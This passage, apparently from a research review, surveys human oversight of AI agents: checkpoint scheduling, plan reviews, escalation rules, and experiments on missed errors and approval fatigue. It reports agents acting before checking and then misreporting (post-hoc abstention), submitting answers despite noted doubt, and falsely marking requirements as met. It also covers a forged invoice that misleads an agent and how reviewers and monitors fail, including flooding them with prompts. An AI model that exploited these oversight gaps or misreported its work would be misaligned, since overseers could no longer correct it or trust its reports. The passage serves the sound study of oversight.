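From step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. The expected time is T*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T*(4)), which gives 1.53. From step 3, the person can check after step 4 or wait until step 5:

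- T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + T*(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53) = 2.39
- T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

In the first line, 0.15 is the chance that step 4 fails, and 0.1275 is the chance that step 4 succeeds and step 5 fails. Waiting is the better option, so T*(3) equals T(3, 5) and the next check goes after step 5. An extra check after step 4 would add a full unit and could save only a little diagnosis and rework.

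In the paper's worked example, the next check after step 2 comes at step 3, but the equation as printed gives step 5 (3.22 units, compared with 3.67 for step 3). Working back to the start with the equation puts checks after steps 2 and 5, so the two least reliable steps each get their own check.

In simulations of 16-step tasks, the model's schedules had more checks around a cluster of error-prone steps. When the agent was right 70% of the time or less at every step, the schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it had a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues compared these schedules with ones that placed checks at random. Tasks took only slightly longer with the best random schedules, which suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact positions, at least when all steps are equally reliable and equally easy to repeat.

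### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on three tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end.

Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). With these checks, tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle 2% less, and those with a late error 4.5% more. Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

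The time saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers planted an error in every pair of runs they compared. About a third of runs would contain no error, based on the success rates they entered into the model, and an extra check only adds time to those runs. A more reliable agent would have more error-free runs.

The model's total time includes waiting for the agent (78%), confirmation (13%) and diagnosis (9%). Someone who does other work while the agent runs may not mind a longer wait but may resent an interruption. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but they were there to supervise the agent and had no other work to return to.

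Diagnosis may matter more than its small share suggests. One participant who could check only at the end was confused about which step to look at. Longer histories could make this worse. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that language models were considerably less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs. If people have the same difficulty, diagnosis would take more time per step as the interval between checks grows, which would favour shorter intervals than in the example, where that time is constant.

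### Uncertain error rates, missed errors and repeated mistakes

Both models take an error rate as input, and published rates go out of date quickly. Zhou and colleagues justified frequent checks partly with benchmarks on which AI models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 completed 30% to 60% of tasks, but current AI models do much better.

The square root reduces the effect of a wrong estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a check takes as much work as 4 steps, and a team assumes that 5% of steps fail when the true rate is 1.25%. The team will check every 7 steps instead of every 16 and do about 12% more work than necessary. If it makes the opposite mistake and checks every 16 steps instead of every 7, it does about 26% more. A team that is unsure should therefore assume the higher rate.

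An average error rate can also hide a lot of variation. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate differed sharply between states of the arithmetic chain, even though the average predicted the total cost well. They prove that if the rate stays between two limits, the expected cost stays between the formula's results for those limits. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating the estimate for each kind of step as the agent succeeds or fails. This can work for ordinary mistakes, but it counts only the errors that somebody noticed.

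Missed errors are a more serious problem. The fixed-interval formula assumes that a check catches any error present, and Zhou and colleagues' model treats every step before an approved state as correct. Participants in their first study missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials, sometimes because they expected the agent to fix it later. If a user approves the draft payment at step 7 without noticing the new account number, a later search for the error will start at step 8 and miss the change at step 6.

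Zhao and colleagues also analyse imperfect checks on single steps. If a reviewer accepts a wrong step with probability a and never rejects a right one, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

ea / (1 − e + ea)

If 5% of steps are wrong and the reviewer misses 30% of those, about 1.6% of accepted steps are wrong. Over 16 steps, the chance of at least one undetected error is 22%, compared with 56% if nobody checks. Checking each step twice would reduce this further only if the second check can catch what the first missed, which is doubtful if the same person looks at the same screen. The 30% miss rate is only an illustration. A later section covers measured detection rates, including whether people catch fewer errors when they have to check more often.

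An agent may also repeat an error after a check has found it. In the models, a new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, whatever went wrong before. Wang and colleagues read the records of their 95 failed runs, without rerunning the agents, and judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, they judged, the fault lay in something the restored agent would follow again, such as its plan or the task description. Similarly, if the harness takes the invoice agent back to step 5 without further instructions, the agent will read the same forged invoice and copy the same account number. Zhou and colleagues' pattern avoids part of this problem because the person tells the agent what went wrong before it tries again. A checkpoint should therefore let the reviewer add an instruction when rejecting the agent's work.

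### Fitting the schedule around an irreversible step

Both models' biggest limitation is that they minimise time and rework, but not harm. Suppose each step of the invoice agent takes five seconds, a check takes 30 seconds, and 1% of steps go wrong. A check then takes as long as six steps, and the fixed-interval formula gives an interval of about 22 steps. The workflow has only ten steps, so the only check would come at the end, after the bank has sent the money. The formula would give an even longer interval for a more reliable agent, although a single wrong payment would cost the company just as much.

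Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that future versions of their model could include money and risk in the cost of redoing a step, and could require a check before high-stakes actions whatever the agent's accuracy. Their five-step example shows how much difference the first change would make. Suppose step 5 is irreversible, and every time the agent completes it in a wrong state, the company loses the equivalent of H units of time. From step 3, the expected times of the two options become equal when

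2.6 + 0.15H = 2.0275 + 0.3H

Solving gives H = 3.8. When H is higher, the next check moves from after step 5 to after step 4. If a confirmation takes 30 seconds, 3.8 units is less than two minutes, so almost any real loss would justify the earlier check.

Moving the check still leaves some of the risk. The moved check catches an error at step 4 before step 5 makes it permanent, but step 5 itself has a 15% chance of going wrong. Only a review of the exact action before it runs can catch an error at step 5 in time. The model doesn't include such a review, because in the model people check only completed steps.

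Evidence from automated checks also suggests that equal spacing is a poor default. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks by a larger model at fixed intervals with checks triggered by certain events. Fixed intervals cost more per task on both benchmarks and were clearly less accurate on WebArena, a set of web tasks with about ten steps each.

A team can combine the two approaches by setting the mandatory checks first, then using a cost model to space any checks between them. The invoice agent would have mandatory checks on the change of bank details at step 6 and the payment at step 8. The remaining stretches are at most five steps long, far below the recommended interval of 22 steps, so further checks would take more time than they save. For a coding agent that runs 200 commands before submitting anything, the same error rate and time per check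 would justify about eight additional checks along the way.

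## Checks on the plan and pauses during the run

A team sets scheduled checks before the run starts, so they can't take into account what the agent finds along the way. Other checks happen when the agent finishes a plan, when it is unsure how to continue, or when the overseer sees something wrong. A harness can easily detect a finished plan. Pausing for uncertainty requires an agent that can recognise when it is unsure, or a rule that substitutes for that judgment, and interrupting requires a person who is watching the run.

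### Reviewing the plan

In a plan review, the agent writes out the steps it intends to take and waits for the user to accept, change or reject them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents that use a web browser. Before the agent opens a page, someone who wants museum tickets can read the proposed steps and tell it to prefer the museums' own websites over resellers.

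The test system in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) lets users rewrite, add or delete steps, or split a step in two. Splitting is useful because the system turns each main step into a single action. In one task, the plan put two currency trades into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because a plan contains many decisions, any of which can be a reason to reject it. If users objected to each decision as rarely as they refuse a permission request, they would still reject 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions, since 1 − 0.97^16 is about 0.39. Most permission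 requests also concern routine commands that deserve approval, as Anthropic acknowledges. Rejecting a plan is also easy because no work has been done yet, and the user may only want a different approach.

The gap therefore can't show whether people are good at finding faults in plans. A better test is to give them plans of known quality, as He and colleagues did. They had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three tasks came with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plan and others could not. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any other.

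Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in every group, which is what people would score if they trusted all six original plans. Only 3% to 27% of participants had calibrated trust on the tasks that began with a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, compared with 75% to 97% on the other tasks. Editing improved the plan with the merged currency trades but made the three correct plans worse, and average quality fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5. Even on the currency task, only 10% to 13% of runs succeeded after participants could edit the plan, compared with none before.

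The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and the participants were paid crowdworkers doing invented errands. A developer reading a plan for their own project knows what they want and has more to lose. But better models may make faults harder to find, because the few that remain are in plans that otherwise look good.

Even a perfect review of the plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes afterward. In He and colleagues' travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It reached a correct result in 3% to 6% of runs when it executed the plan unattended, and in 22% or 23% when participants checked each action. Agents also abandon parts of their plans, as the coding sessions described earlier show. A sensible plan may also make people less careful. In small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues,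 participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

### When to ask for the plan

A misunderstanding about the goal is usually easiest to correct at the start. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at set points during the run. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks with software tools, agents that lacked part of the goal solved 78% of tasks when they received the information 10% of the way through the run. They solved 50% when they received it 30% of the way through, and 39% when they received it 70% of the way through, which was no better than never receiving it (40%).

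On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first tenth of the run, while information about inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful until about halfway. The paper's summary presents the result about goals as general, but it does not hold on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. There, information about the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even when it arrived 90% of the way through.

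These results favour an early plan review, but an agent that plans before exploring its environment will miss a lot. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured facts in coding and database tasks and counted how many of these gaps the agents asked about. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read whatever it needs, without being able to change anything, before asking for its plan.

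### When the agent stops itself

An agent can also stop when it is unsure whether to continue. It may ask the user a question or decline to go on, which researchers call abstention. An organisation can leave this decision to the model or write escalation rules that specify when the agent must stop and ask. A confidence rule applies when the agent's estimate of its chance of being right falls below a set level. A budget rule applies after a set number of steps, failed attempts or euros. A scope rule applies when the agent proposes something outside the request or the approved plan.

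The right threshold for a confidence rule depends on the stakes. If a question costs c, a mistake costs L, and the answer would reliably prevent the mistake, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds c/L. If a question takes €1 of an employee's time and a mistake would lose a €9,000 payment, that threshold is about 0.01%. Probably no model can estimate its own chance of error that precisely, so for large payments a confidence rule amounts to asking every time.

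The harness can apply budget and scope rules without relying on the model's assessment of itself. For example, in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts, but the harness can go back to asking the user if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Several studies from 2026 tested how well agents decide for themselves whether to proceed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other or ask about it. The second task differs from the first by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly,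 and 13 handled fewer than half.

Some agents recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, they cancelled first, found no suitable replacement, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. It leaves the user without a flight, though the final message may sound cautious. A harness could prevent this by holding the cancellation until the agent has found a replacement.

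Trinh and colleagues gave their agents a tool for questioning a simulated expert. The four models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they were given all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. The drop is steep partly because each task had three to five gaps, and an agent had to fill all of them to pass.

The models failed for different reasons. OpenAI's models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of one category of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning could pause the run in such cases, but not when the reasoning shows no doubt.

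Agents that do ask questions may ask them late. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Newer models and harnesses have both improved. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 60 pairs of possible and impossible tasks. In a basic harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly stopped on 53.3% of the impossible tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 81.7%. The researchers then improved the harness without changing the models. They ran an agent based on a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had a language model diagnose its failures. An automated optimiser used the diagnoses to rewrite the harness's prompts, tools and control logic, and the system generated new tasks to target the remaining weaknesses.

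After six rounds, Luna stopped on 83.3% of the impossible tasks in the separate test set, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of the possible ones, up from 68.3%. An added instruction to abstain when appropriate worked less well. With it, Luna stopped on 68.3% of the impossible tasks and completed 63.3% of the possible ones. The new harness also helped the other 19 models, and Astra's abstention rate rose to 91.7%. The test set is small, so Astra's gain amounts to six tasks. The additional checks roughly doubled the typical cost of a run.

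One of the optimiser's changes made the agent reconcile evidence from different sources before acting. The invoice agent has no such step, even though it has read both the old account number and the new one.

Even a well-designed harness of this kind may not help when the agent is confidently wrong, and a forger will try to make it confident. The forged invoice could include a notice that the supplier has changed banks, which would explain the two different account numbers, so the agent would no longer see a contradiction. The benchmarks mostly test whether agents notice gaps and conflicts, so good scores on them are weak evidence that an agent would stop for a skilled forgery. An overseer also cannot assume that all is well because the agent has not asked a question. A scope rule is less vulnerable because the harness compares the proposed action with the request, regardless of what the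 agent has concluded from the invoice.

### Interrupts and experienced users

People can also stop the agent when they see a problem themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how often users of Claude Code do this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.)

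Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. People interrupted mainly to supply technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

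Anthropic says the rise in interruptions suggests some form of active monitoring. The figures could also mean that experienced users oversee agents better, because they have stopped approving every step and intervene when it matters, but that is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste, because Claude Code's defaults at the time required new users to approve each action. The pattern may not carry over to work such as paying invoices, because software is unusually easy to test.

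There are other reasons for doubt. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing a request, so they may make the same corrections by interrupting it. Users who were unhappy with the tool may also have quit long before their 750th session. And the increase in interruptions is small in absolute terms, since about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes these users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

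The larger problem is that the study counted interruptions but not the errors that people missed. Interrupting 9% of turns is excellent if 10% needed it, but poor if 30% did. The February study therefore shows that experienced users supervise differently, not that they supervise better. A fair test would plant errors and compare how many new and experienced users catch. A later section covers an experiment with planted commands from Anthropic's August announcement.

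Many users would rather do other work while the agent runs, as did eight of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study. People also seem to oversee agents less as the work gets harder. Anthropic estimates that people were involved in at most 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks sent through its developer interface, and at most 67% on highly complex ones. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, so plan reviews and interrupts make up more of these users' remaining oversight.

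### Which trigger would catch the forged bank details

A user reviewing the plan at step 3 would miss the forgery, because the agent writes its plan before it looks up the supplier. If the agent had to finish its lookups first, the plan could include the line "Change the supplier's account from the one ending 2038 to the one ending 4471, as stated on the invoice, then pay". Many users would stop to question that change. But this check works only if the harness requires plans to list every change to a record, with the old and new values, and pauses again when the agent attempts a change that the plan left out.

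The agent would pause on its own only if it compared the two account numbers and treated the difference as a problem. Current models would probably do this in some runs, but a company can't count on it, especially if the invoice includes an explanation for the change. A budget rule wouldn't help, because the run is short and nothing in it fails.

An interrupt is the least likely to work. At five seconds per step, the user would have about ten seconds after step 6 to open the supplier record, realise that the account number is new and press stop.

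A scope rule is the most dependable of these options. The user asked the agent to pay an invoice and said nothing about changing bank details, so the harness would pause at step 6 even if the agent had no doubts. The rule would also cover changes that a list of dangerous actions might omit, such as a new contact phone number for the supplier, which a forger could use to intercept a later call. But the user still decides, and may see the new number on a genuine-looking invoice and approve the change without calling the supplier.

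## What people catch at a checkpoint

A pause at step 6 helps only if the reviewer rejects the forged account number. More generally, adding a human check makes an agent safer only if reviewers pay attention to the request, understand what it shows, tell a right action from a wrong one, and act on their conclusion. Recent experiments show people failing at each of these.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

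Anthropic reported the largest experiment in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

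Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

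If fatigue is the cause, adding prompts can make an agent less safe. Suppose a harness requires approval for 60% of an agent's dangerous actions, and the prompts are rare enough that people refuse 17% of those actions. People then stop about 10% of all dangerous actions. If the harness requires approval for every dangerous action and many harmless ones, and the refusal rate for dangerous actions falls to 5%, people stop only 5% of them.

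If people checking the earlier 16-step workflow missed 86% of errors, as the testers did, there would still be a 51% chance of at least one undetected error, only slightly below the 56% chance with no checks.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If they would also approve 86% of the dangerous ones, then an approved command is only about 11% less likely to be dangerous than one nobody has looked at.

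Frequent prompts can also lead people to stop answering them altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Because the study collected only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

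The tester experiment is limited because the testers worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so a bad command would have done them no harm. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. People protecting their own work might therefore refuse bad commands more often. They may also rely on other safeguards. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it and reviewed its work afterwards.

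Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the results supported a decision to make that product the default. The experiment covered only one kind of error, an obviously dangerous command, which is easier to spot than a forged account number. The exact rate of 13.6% therefore probably won't apply to other workplaces, but the test conditions alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%.

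People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

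Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and participants spent only about two and a half minutes on their decisions. A reviewer who sees a bad request every few prompts has a reason to keep reading, but real agents rarely make bad requests that often. Yan's unwanted actions also weren't necessarily mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad it did.

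### Small errors in long records

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error in a long trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies in which employees of a large technology company checked the work of the browser agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a trace that listed three added items, although the cart contained only two. Participants had plenty of evidence from plans, descriptions and screenshots,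 but many found it long and repetitive.

The second study compared three shorter formats: a flowchart of the agent's process, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification, which listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

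For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

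The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The entire gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old interface, so they caught no additional errors with the new one. The new interface also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

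One possible reason is that the new interface put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent reported as met, even if the report was false. In the invoice case, a green check mark next to "Order matches" would probably give the user false reassurance.

### How careful checking fails

Programmers can test code as well as read about it, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as inspecting the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

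The researchers gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which those checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

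The researchers also traced how far each attempt got:

| What participants did | Silent defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 28 of the 43 failures, participants checked further, but their checks never exposed the defect. Very few failures came from doing no extra checking. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

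A reviewer of the invoice payment could make the same kind of mistake and still look diligent, by carefully checking the amount, the supplier's name and the order number, all of which are correct.

Time was a better sign of effective oversight than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair. The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of defects, since participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

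A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they had completed one correct task between the two, they fixed one of 11. The second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers of reliable agents will usually be at their least careful, because nearly every action they see is correct.

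### When people follow the agent's attention

Supervising an agent can also change what people look at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied manipulative website designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or terms that hide the sharing of personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could stop a task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

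Supervision generally helped. Compared with people working alone, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the 16 tasks, equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.) Much of the benefit came from caution. Supervisors often stopped the task without recognising the manipulation, because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping was easy in the study because nobody needed the purchase or the booking.

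The supervisors also noticed less of the page. They reported seeing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling. Someone supervising the invoice agent could easily look only at the invoice it has open and miss the old account number on the purchase order.

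Supervisors avoided the manipulation least often on five tasks, with rates from 25% to 82%. These were the only five tasks on which Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation in an earlier test without supervisors, so its pauses were in sensible places. But on three of the five, at least half of the supervisors still let the manipulation succeed. The percentages for individual tasks are rough because each had only about 11 people.

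Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between placing oversight well and using it well. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between the person and the agent, and in how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often participants encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected it once they could see it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' success in stopping the remaining ones did not improve as much.

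This makes prevention, such as removing the invoice agent's permission to change bank details, more attractive than detection. Organisations should keep checkpoints for actions they can't forbid.

### Whether overseeing erodes the skill it needs

The experiments described so far each lasted a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight gets worse over months and years because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators get less practice and lose touch with the situation, but they still have to take control in unusual cases, which need the most skill.

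An employee who has entered invoices by hand for years may remember that a supplier has always used the same bank. A successor who has only approved the agent's payments won't remember this, and will be less likely to question a new account number.

The argument assumes that reviewers need skill to catch errors and that supervising agents reduces that skill. There is some direct evidence for the first assumption. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

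The evidence that supervising agents reduces skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other automated systems, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they ran no experiment of their own. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at fixing defects. That comparison can't show whether anyone's skill had declined, because the researchers tested each person on only one occasion. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months and compare them with colleagues who still do the work by hand.

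Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but note that tired or unskilled reviewers may not use them well, and that no interface can make up for a working day that is too long.

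They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a potential risk, not something they have observed.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious response to approval fatigue is to send people fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model in which reviewers tire, so sending them too many actions reduces safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. The model shows that fewer prompts can be better if its assumption about how reviewers tire is right, but it doesn't measure real reviewers' behavior.

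Yan did test fewer prompts on people, and found no improvement. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, while those who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6%.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who answered a prompt for every action.

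Part of that difference may come from who saw the prompts, because anyone who chose "never" was not asked. But the overall figure of 40% includes the actions that those rules blocked, so the rules did protect people less. The experiment was also a poor test of fatigue, because participants were probably not very tired after two minutes and 18 prompts. Fewer prompts might still help someone who answers hundreds a day.

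A harness can also reduce approval prompts by learning from past answers, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a harness turns 20 approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent permission, it removes a weak check without replacing it.

Another common proposal is to show reviewers an action's exact arguments, but reviewers can't always tell from these what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. Anthropic's testers could read the dangerous command, and 86% still approved it. Some commands reveal almost nothing about their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

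A better prompt would show what the action changes. Many coding tools already do this for file edits by displaying the old and new versions side by side. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) extends the idea to commands. Its system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment, records the effects on files and network connections, and gives the approver a report about 99% shorter than the raw record. If the approver refuses, the system rolls the command back.

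On two sets of test tasks, Caper had fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems. But the approver was a language model, so the results don't show whether people would make better decisions with the same report. The closest test with people is Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, in which linking claims to evidence saved people time but didn't help them catch more errors. Reviewers still need to see both account numbers at step 6, but that alone may not be enough.

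There is better evidence from people on questions that force a judgement. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before accepting or rejecting a draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered how the result would differ if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

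The questions about assumptions did the most to reduce overreliance, which is accepting AI output that should have been rejected, and they did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, so a company that chose its questions by user satisfaction could pick the less effective kind. The study covered writing, where people expect to spend time on a draft, but someone who has to answer the same question 100 times a day may start typing the same answer each time.

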